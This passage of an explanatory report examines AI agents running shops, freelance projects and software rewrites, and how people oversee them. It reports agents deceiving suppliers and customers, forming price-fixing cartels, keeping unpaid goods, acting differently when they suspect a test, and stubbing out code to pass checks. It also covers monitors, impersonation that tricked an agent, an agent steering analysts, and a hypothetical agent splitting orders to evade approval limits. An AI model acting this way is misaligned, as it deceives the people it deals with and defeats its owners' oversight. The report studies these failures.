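The harness also made a large difference. Average final assets were 53% higher with Hermes than with ReAct, and seven of the eight models did better with Hermes. Shi and colleagues didn't test Hermes's planning tools separately from its memory and code tools, so the gain can't all be credited to planning. A more direct test would give an agent the product choices that the people made for each month and let it decide everything else. If it then earned nearly as much as they did, its own choice of subgoals would be the main problem.

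In *CEO-Bench* (2026), agents manage a company that starts with $1 million. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than that, and a program with fixed rules beat them all. In MerchantBench, by contrast, 10 of the 16 combinations of model and harness beat the rule-based program. The results may differ because of how good each program's rules were.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tested 18 models on running another online shop for a year. GPT-5.6 Sol earned about 14 times its starting money, but four models went bankrupt in some of their runs. Two runs of GPT-5.5 failed as early as day 17, before the shop had received any revenue. The agent most likely committed money it would need before its customers' payments arrived, as the mug shop might if it spent its rent money on stock.

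### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete paid projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 real projects from 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on them, an average of at least 25 hours each. Human judges compare the agent's work with a professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

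When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), or about 39 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives that score for Claude Fable 5, followed by 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The earlier leader, Opus 4.6, had reached 4.2%. The newer models also had better harnesses, which may explain some of the gain, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes.

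An agent has to find its own subgoals to turn a client's brief into a finished building design. But agents can also fail because they model a roof badly or can't see that a video looks wrong, and the automation rate doesn't separate these failures from planning failures. The projects are also self-contained. No supplier goes bankrupt halfway through, and no project uses up money that another needs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that because of this, even a high score wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job.

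The two best models on the index, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, did worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2, so a model that is good at delivering a defined project evidently isn't always good at running a business. Project delivery also differs from what METR's time horizon measures, since models that can complete many software tasks of 16 hours or more still fail most freelance projects of similar length.

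### Profits from lies and price-fixing

Some of the highest scores came from conduct that a real owner couldn't accept. Andon Labs tells the agents to make as much money as possible, but doesn't tell them to deceive anyone. Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers about buying only from them and to customers about refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented rival bids and ignored complaints that warranted refunds.

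In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another, trade and send money. Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix prices, which raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent them to expensive suppliers. In other internal simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. The three models Andon Labs tested in September didn't collude, but all deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, which won three of the four Arena games, kept goods it hadn't paid for.

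An agent can plan well while behaving badly. Fable 5 planned to dictate a competitor's prices, and set itself the subgoal of first turning the competitor into a dependent wholesale customer. A high balance can therefore be evidence that an agent plans ahead, but it is not evidence that the agent should be trusted to run a business.

Agents may also act differently because they suspect that their business isn't real. Petersson described a case in which Fable 5 considered keeping a customer's refund because a simulated customer couldn't suffer. Suspicion can also lower an agent's score. In November, the Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in 12th place on Vending-Bench 2. The model recognised the test and recalled from the original paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It took a supplier's bankruptcy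 for a trap and placed only small orders, so it never qualified for wholesale prices.

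## Real businesses and projects run by AI agents

Since 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs have let AI agents run small businesses with real customers, first in offices and then on shopping streets. These customers bargain, joke and lie, and no formula determines what they will buy. Andon Labs took part in every trial, so the trials are not independent of one another.

### An office shop that lost money

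Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. Andon Labs staff stocked the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, also played the wholesaler.

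Claudius found suppliers quickly and took up a customer's suggestion to sell unusual items by pre-order, but the shop still lost money. The biggest loss began when an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius bought a lot of them and sold them below cost. Its mistakes had several causes.

| What Claudius did | Probable type of failure |
|---|---|
| Let an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink pass, although the drink costs $15 online | Planning: it didn't make the sale a subgoal |
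| Quoted prices for metal cubes before finding out what they cost | Planning, if the order of the steps is part of the plan |
| Sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where it was free | Domain judgement |
| Told customers to pay into an account it had invented | Execution: it made up a detail |
| Announced the end of discount codes, then offered them again within days | Long-run coherence: it didn't keep to its plan |

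Claudius eventually agreed to drop its discount codes after an employee pointed out that an employee discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were employees. A better planner would have made the same decision. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests, and says that memory was also a substantial problem.

Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. But it expected that better instructions and tools would fix many of the failures, and it continued the trial with both.

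### A manager and a checklist

The second report, also titled *Project Vend*, appeared in December 2025. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later on 4.5. It had a database of customers and orders, an inventory that showed what each item had cost, a web browser, and a way to collect payment before ordering. It still couldn't pay for anything itself, so it had to check with a person before every purchase.

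Anthropic also added a level of planning. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set subgoals for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back to Seymour Cash.

After Cash arrived as manager, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved nearly 90% of requests to treat customers leniently, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. On a $10 item, a 20% discount costs the shop $2, while a refund costs it $10.

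Cash's bookkeeping was also unreliable. One of its messages gave a quarterly target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. On some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

Anthropic concluded that the manager, Cash, wasn't much help and that the shop may have started to make money in spite of it. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

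Procedures worked much better. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but they were more realistic. Anthropic described this as rediscovering that "bureaucracy matters", because checklists store what an organisation has learned from earlier mistakes.

The checklist is a refinement written by people, much like the recipes in HTN planning. It broke "quote a price" into smaller steps for Claudius, whereas Cash's targets specified only what to achieve. Claudius apparently had more trouble with the steps than with the targets. A third agent, which designed and ordered branded clothing, also did well, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

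This was a rare but uncontrolled field test of an added planning level. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same months, and its employees grew tired of haggling for discounts. Anthropic also tried only one manager. A manager with a stronger model or better records might have helped.

Weekly losses became rare, but people still had to step in. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* reports that Anthropic also lent the system to *Wall Street Journal* reporters, who talked it into giving away its entire stock.

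### Seven vending machines

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. One agent uses the name "Vendings and Stuff", which is also the name of Anthropic's shop, so the report's cases probably overlap with Anthropic's. The machines had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods to over 500 people, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly intervened.

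According to Andon Labs' report, the agents handle smaller tasks well but "struggle with long-term planning and general judgment". Few people have watched as many AI-run businesses, so this is some of the best testimony from the field that planning is a bottleneck. However, Andon Labs doesn't count failures by type, and most of the incidents it describes involve poor judgement or eagerness to please.

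In the most expensive incident, an agent held a "Happy Hour" and sold a customer $50,000 in store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the same credit. It also accepted a $1 order for a Tesla Cybertruck. When someone asked whether the offer was financially viable, the agent estimated that the goods would cost about $493,000 and bring in $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

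The agent could do the calculations, but did them only after someone raised the subject. Andon Labs found that reminding agents of their profit goal helped them keep pursuing it. Jung and Jung's agents improved when they had to compare their situation with a subgoal before each action. In both cases, the agents had been failing to use a goal they already had.

People also caught many errors before they became expensive. Andon Labs reviewed at least some outgoing emails, handled refunds and approved final purchases. Customers once copied the profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but the orders needed a person's approval and never went out.

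At one site, a chief executive agent supervised two operating agents. When customers wanted refunds and the staff didn't answer for about half an hour, the chief executive declared a payment "apocalypse" and wrote a series of useless notes and tasks. This resembles the collapses in Vending-Bench.

By June 2026, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs was far more positive. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said that people probably couldn't run the original machine much better than the AI. He gave no financial accounts to support this, and testing it would require a person to run a similar machine.

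A trial at Fortune, the magazine that interviewed Petersson, went less smoothly. About 25 editors and reporters asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before. The goods arrived barely in time. Petersson said the agent was very good at a single task but "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once. The immediate failure was in Vendo's records, since it had no reason to replan purchases it had already recorded as made.

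### A boutique in San Francisco

Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, on 10 April 2026. Its manager is an agent named Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the opening, according to Shop Association. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000 and a company credit card, and that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month.

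Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired two employees. It also found painters online, instructed them by phone and paid them. Petersson has said that Luna has "full autonomy" apart from the lease, but according to Moneywise, his staff still approve significant purchases. Andon Labs also obtained the permits, is the legal employer of the shop's workers and handles personnel matters, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Bloomberg.

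The shop's first results were poor. RetailOwner's *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, drawing on the New York Times, reports early revenue of only $2,000, and the Bloomberg report put the loss at about $13,000. A later article, t3n's *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (2026), says the shop was still losing money but its employees were content.

Luna estimated that the shop had to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $247 a day, and wages add about $229 if the two employees work full time at an assumed $20 an hour. If the $500 is total sales, only about $25 a day is left for the goods themselves and every other bill, so the target is much too low. If it is what remains after paying for the goods, the estimate is reasonable. An agent that confused sales with what remains after paying for the goods could meet its subgoal every day and still run out of money.

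Some of Luna's errors were planning failures. For example, it scheduled too few people for a busy weekend, then changed the schedule after talking to the team. It also ordered too many kinds of scented candles, which could be bad planning or a poor sense of what sells.

Another error was mainly a failure of memory. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, and that someone had to remind it.

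Axel Backlund, the other founder, comes closer to blaming planning for the losses. He told the New York Times that Luna could buy goods, set reasonable prices and find staff "individually", but that "a strategic element" might be missing. This fits a weakness at the upper level of a planning hierarchy, which has to decide what kind of shop would attract enough customers to pay the rent.

*On Running a Real Business*, Luna's own account after 13 days, complicates this explanation. Luna mentions sales on commission for local artists and a new book club. It also writes that novelty brings people in only once, so the shop needs good products to bring them back. Luna could name a sensible strategy, but its own account is poor evidence that it followed one.

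The losses also don't prove that Luna is worse than a person. Nobody gave a human manager the same budget, rent and location, and new shops often lose money at first. The publicity could distort the results in either direction. Some customers come because an AI runs the shop, which raises sales, and Andon Labs has reasons to keep a losing shop open. Backlund and Petersson say they want to learn where agents fail. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing the company.

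### A café without a stove

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, with human baristas making the coffee and an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, in charge. Mona received the lease and some starting capital once the premises were found. According to *An AI Agent Runs This Experimental Swedish Café*, Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. Petersson says the café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities.

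These are long administrative tasks with several steps that depend on one another, and Mona seems to have completed them well. Official requirements may have helped, because an application form lists what the applicant must supply and an official then accepts or rejects the application.

Mona had more trouble with the stock. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the software developer Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

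In planning terms, Mona ignored a precondition when it ordered the eggs, since cooking them requires a stove. Using canned tomatoes met the subgoal of reducing waste but made the sandwiches worse. People noticed both mistakes only after Mona had placed the orders.

Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that, as of May, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. Some of the money spent would have gone on setup, so these figures don't show the café's operating profit or loss.

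### Half a million lines in 11 days

Agents have done much better on a large software project. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how agents translated Bun, a program he created to run and package JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code. Sumner was the only engineer on the rewrite, which took 11 days and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

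Many of Bun's bugs came from mistakes in managing memory, which Rust's compiler can often detect. (A compiler turns source code into a program the computer can run, and rejects code that breaks the language's rules.) Sumner used about 50 workflows, automated loops that hand tasks to agents, with up to 64 agents running at a time. The work went through five stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust. The model turned the discussion into a written guide.
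2. The agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448.
3. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents divided these among themselves.
4. They got Bun's basic commands to run.
5. They worked through Bun's test suite, a large collection of programs that check whether Bun behaves correctly. After the first full run on the test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

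In most stages, one agent made a change and two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Another agent applied the corrections. The reviewers had a narrower and more critical job than Seymour Cash did.

Every test passed before Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, and he reports that nobody deleted or skipped any of them. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or roughly 31 cents per line of the original code. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which supports the claim that the new Bun is in everyday use.

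Sumner, not the agents, made the two most important planning decisions, which were to translate everything at once and to keep the structure of the old code. He also set the order of the stages, watched the workflows and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, for instance, agents working in the same folder undid one another's changes, so he banned the commands responsible. The project resembles the half of the bottleneck test in which researchers supply a good plan, and the old code provided much of the plan's detail. It is strong evidence that agents can carry out a long plan, but much weaker evidence that they can make one.

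Sumner also has an interest in the result, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. He might never have published a detailed report if the rewrite had failed. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* quotes him as writing on 5 May that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out". Failed rewrites at other companies may have gone unreported, so one success doesn't show how often such projects work.

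### Why tests make subgoals easier

Each failing test in Bun gives the agent a subgoal, and running the test shows within seconds or minutes whether the agent has achieved it. The compiler and test suite produced thousands of these subgoals, so nobody had to invent them one by one.

Tests also help agents handle subgoals that undo one another. Repairing one part of Bun may break another, but rerunning the whole test suite will often reveal the damage. Agents can then correct the change or restore the earlier version. The Bun agents had several such checks, including the compiler, the reviewers and more than a million assertions in the tests.

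The agent gets much slower and less certain feedback from the mug shop. Suppose the shop sells ten mugs a day on average, and the agent is testing whether a higher price would cut this to nine. If daily sales vary randomly (following a Poisson distribution), the agent needs about 76 days at each price before the expected difference is twice its standard error. Answering this one question about one product would take 152 days, and the quarter has only 90. A change in the season or a new competitor could still spoil the comparison. The agent also can't return to 1 January and try the other price on the same customers.

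An agent can pass a check without serving the goal. When Sumner asked the agents to make the code compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which achieved the subgoal without producing a working program. He told the reviewers to reject code that needed a long comment to justify a workaround, and the problem stopped within hours.

The tests also missed some errors. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. In one, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the old code had used up to 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects.

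A shop can still break parts of its work into steps that an agent can check. The procedure in the second phase of Project Vend did this for price quotes, since Claudius could look up an item's cost before promising to sell it. The same check would have prevented most of the losses on metal cubes. Luna has no similar way to check whether a boutique should stock so many candles, and may learn this only after buying them.

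## Usage records and surveys: how much human oversight remains

Andon Labs' staff approve Luna's significant purchases but let the agent set the work schedule, so it runs some parts of the shop more independently than others. The table shows the four main ways people can oversee a business function, using restocking the mug shop as an example.

| Degree of oversight | What the owner does |
|---|---|
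| Approves each step | Reads every email and order before the agent sends it |
| Reviews results | Lets the agent compare suppliers and prepare an order, then checks the order |
| Handles exceptions | Steps in only if the agent asks for help or an order exceeds $500 |
| Only sets the goal | Looks at the account on 31 March |

An owner might approve every payment but never read an email, so a figure for "human involvement" means little unless the reader knows which decisions people still make.

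### How programmers supervise agents

The most detailed records concern programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, along with 998,481 tool calls made through the company's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model, rather than the researchers, read and classified the records.

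Claude Code needs the user's approval for every action unless the user turns this requirement off. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned off approval completely in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the periods between the agent starting work and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. With experience, users move from approving each step towards watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

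Experienced users interrupt the agent in 9% of turns, so they are likely to interrupt at least once in a long session. If interruptions are independent, the chance is 85% over 20 turns.

The agents also worked for longer at a time. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that people give agents less independence than the agents could handle. Among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

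If Anthropic is right, users' limited trust holds these agents back more than planning does. However, the longest turns are weak evidence about ordinary use, and a long turn isn't necessarily a successful one. The users and their tasks also changed during those months, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in customers trusting its agents.

A person seemed to be involved in 73% of tool calls on Anthropic's API. The true share is probably lower, because the classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none. Involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), although complex tasks need more planning. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex work. Customers may also review the results later in their own systems, where Anthropic can't observe them.

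Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, seemed irreversible. At that rate, the mug shop's owner could approve every irreversible action by checking 72 of the quarter's 9,000 tool calls. The real number would be higher, because a shop's agent sends more emails than a programming agent does.

Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programmers can test code before they use it, so they can safely let an agent work alone for a while. Anthropic calls it an open question whether people in other fields will come to do the same. It notes that checking an agent's work in law or finance may take significant effort, which could make people slower to trust agents there.

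### Why agents stop and people interrupt

Anthropic also sorted 500,000 turns that Claude Code ended itself and 500,000 human interruptions by cause. The table lists the most common causes.

| Who stopped the work | Cause | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
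| | To ask for passwords or other access | 12% |
| | To get approval before acting | 11% |
| Person | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| | The person had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| | The person wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| | The requirements changed | 5% |

Requests for access and approval make up 23% of the agent's stops. Better planning wouldn't remove most of these, because an agent with a perfect plan would still need passwords and permission. Better planning might reduce the 35% of stops in which the agent offers a choice of approaches, but some of those choices depend on what the user wants. The mug shop's agent can work out which supplier is cheaper, but not whether the owner would rather sell fewer, handmade mugs.

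Humans most often interrupt agents because of missing context, which is mainly a lack of knowledge. However, these shares are based on the number of stops and don't reflect how important each one was. One interruption that keeps an agent from following a bad plan for a week may matter more than ten requests for a password.

### Research inside the AI companies

AI companies have more experience with agents than almost any other business, so they are a good place to look for functions that agents run alone. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in AI development and proposes a 0-to-5 scale for how far AI has automated each one. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together. At level 4, "leads", AI completes most of the task from a broad request, and a person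 supervises, corrects and approves the output. Level 5, "autonomous", involves little or no human work.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index, based on this scale, of its own research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% is at level 3 or above. Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured.

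When Claude "leads," a person still corrects the work and approves the output, which corresponds to reviewing results in the mug shop. To reach level 5, Claude would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a person. The index is also a self-assessment, in which Anthropic had its own models make the ratings using Slack messages and other internal documents.

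The rise since February is still striking. In an earlier survey, most employees told Anthropic they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. The two figures measure different things, because an employee who still has to approve the output may not consider the work fully delegated.

Anthropic already relies on people mostly to handle exceptions in security monitoring. Mint reports that its agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and that an automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. It would take about 160 years of full-time work to read a billion decisions at one second each. These monitors check for dangerous behaviour, but not whether an experiment was worth running.

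OpenAI found that, over six months of work at the company, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write, and that people still set the research priorities. Agents may be bad at choosing research goals, or OpenAI may prefer that people choose them. The share of text is a poor measure of how much agents plan, because a plan of a few lines can direct days of work.

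METR, an outside assessor with access to Anthropic's staff and unpublished results from August to October, reached a similar view of the company. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making about two years' progress in one (range 1.3 to 3 years). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, even though it found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants rather than leaving them to work alone.

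The public can't check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep other developers from using it.

### When human attention runs out

Several of these records suggest that people's time limits how much agents can do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the agents that employees directed worked six times as many hours as the employees did. Even staff in non-technical jobs would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. The paper calls human attention "the bottleneck for agent output".

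The agents' hours measure how long they ran, not how much useful work they did. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on the study, notes that the study used company records, surveys and 17 interviews and was not an experiment. The company was also growing quickly, so the study can't separate the effects of AI from those of growth.

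Accounts differ on how long agents wait for people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* says they spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, waiting for people causes 80% of the delays, which could amount to much less than 80% of session time. An agent may also be waiting simply because its user is away.

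Employees are spending more time managing agents. The share of sessions that involved setting up, directing or supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing describes the same change among engineers. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September, while engineers spent more time directing and reviewing.

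The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* relates the delay in code review to Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it becomes faster. If people's review takes up a share r of the original time and agents do everything else s times faster, the whole process speeds up by this factor:

1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

Suppose human review takes 20% of the time and agents do the rest ten times faster. The whole process is then 3.6 times faster. Infinitely fast agents would raise that speedup only to 5, but halving the review time with the same agents would raise it to 5.6. He et al. (2026) likewise identify human review as a limit when agents write faster.

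Planning may still be the underlying problem if people review so much because they have seen agents follow bad plans. Better planning would then reduce review time too. To find out, researchers would have to record what reviewers correct. If most corrections changed the agent's subgoals, planning would be the main cause, whereas corrections to typing errors or invented facts would suggest problems with execution.

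### Businesses outside the AI industry

In its August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

Neither figure measures oversight. A company that uses agents in every department may still have people approve each step. The profit figure could be flat because agents plan badly, because checking their work costs too much, or because companies need more time to reorganise around agents.

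In September 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of business uses of its API were automation, meaning the model largely did the task for the user. On its chat site, the share was about half. But automating a task is much less than automating a business function. An agent can sort every invoice a shop receives while the owner still decides which ones to pay.

### What would keep people involved if agents planned well

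Even a good plan can have a bad result, so people need to check the agent's work. These checks protect more when people judge the work independently. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers had 50 professional analysts advise a fictional farming cooperative with help from Claude Code. At four points, the analysts had to choose between two reasonable methods. A coin toss secretly decided which method the agent would argue for.

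The analysts chose the agent's method 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without its influence. Analysts who had already stated a view switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. When explaining their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned where those arguments came from.

The researchers had deliberately given the agent strong preferences, and both methods were defensible, so the analysts weren't accepting obvious mistakes. Analysts who worked with AI also finished faster and made fewer serious errors. The danger for a business is that an owner may approve an agent's strategy without really judging it. The records would then show human involvement, although the agent had in effect made the decision.

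Permission to spend money and sign contracts is a separate constraint. The mug shop's agent can't pay a supplier until someone gives it access to the account, and the bank or the supplier may insist on dealing with a person. Liability gives the owner a reason to limit that access. If the agent signs a bad contract or sells a dangerous product, the injured party will seek compensation from the business, because an AI agent has no money or legal standing of its own. Better planning would make such losses less likely, but the owner would still bear any that occurred.

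Some laws also require human involvement. In September 2026, California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. An agent like Luna could still monitor lateness and recommend a dismissal, but a person would have to take part in the decision. In terms of the mug shop example, a person could not just set the goal and leave dismissals to the agent.

The European Union's AI Act is more flexible. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them. High-risk uses include hiring and dismissal, but not ordinary work such as ordering mugs. A person doesn't have to approve every step, so a company could often comply by having a trained supervisor who can intervene. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into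 regulated products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Security is another reason to keep limits on an agent, because anyone who deceives it can use whatever access it has. A human approval step stopped the sale of $5 MacBooks after customers impersonated an Andon Labs employee. In 2026, agents from more than one AI company also took unauthorised actions, including break-ins at outside organisations.

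Better planning could even increase the need for oversight. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to the actions and systems it had permission to use.

Better planning may not have caused Astra's behaviour, but it could cause similar trouble in a business. Suppose the mug shop's owner wants to approve any order above $500, and the agent decides that it needs $900 of stock. An agent that plans poorly may give up or ask for help, but one that pursues its subgoal more persistently may notice that it can place two orders of $450. Neither order would need approval, so an owner who only handles exceptions would learn of the purchase after the agent had spent the money.
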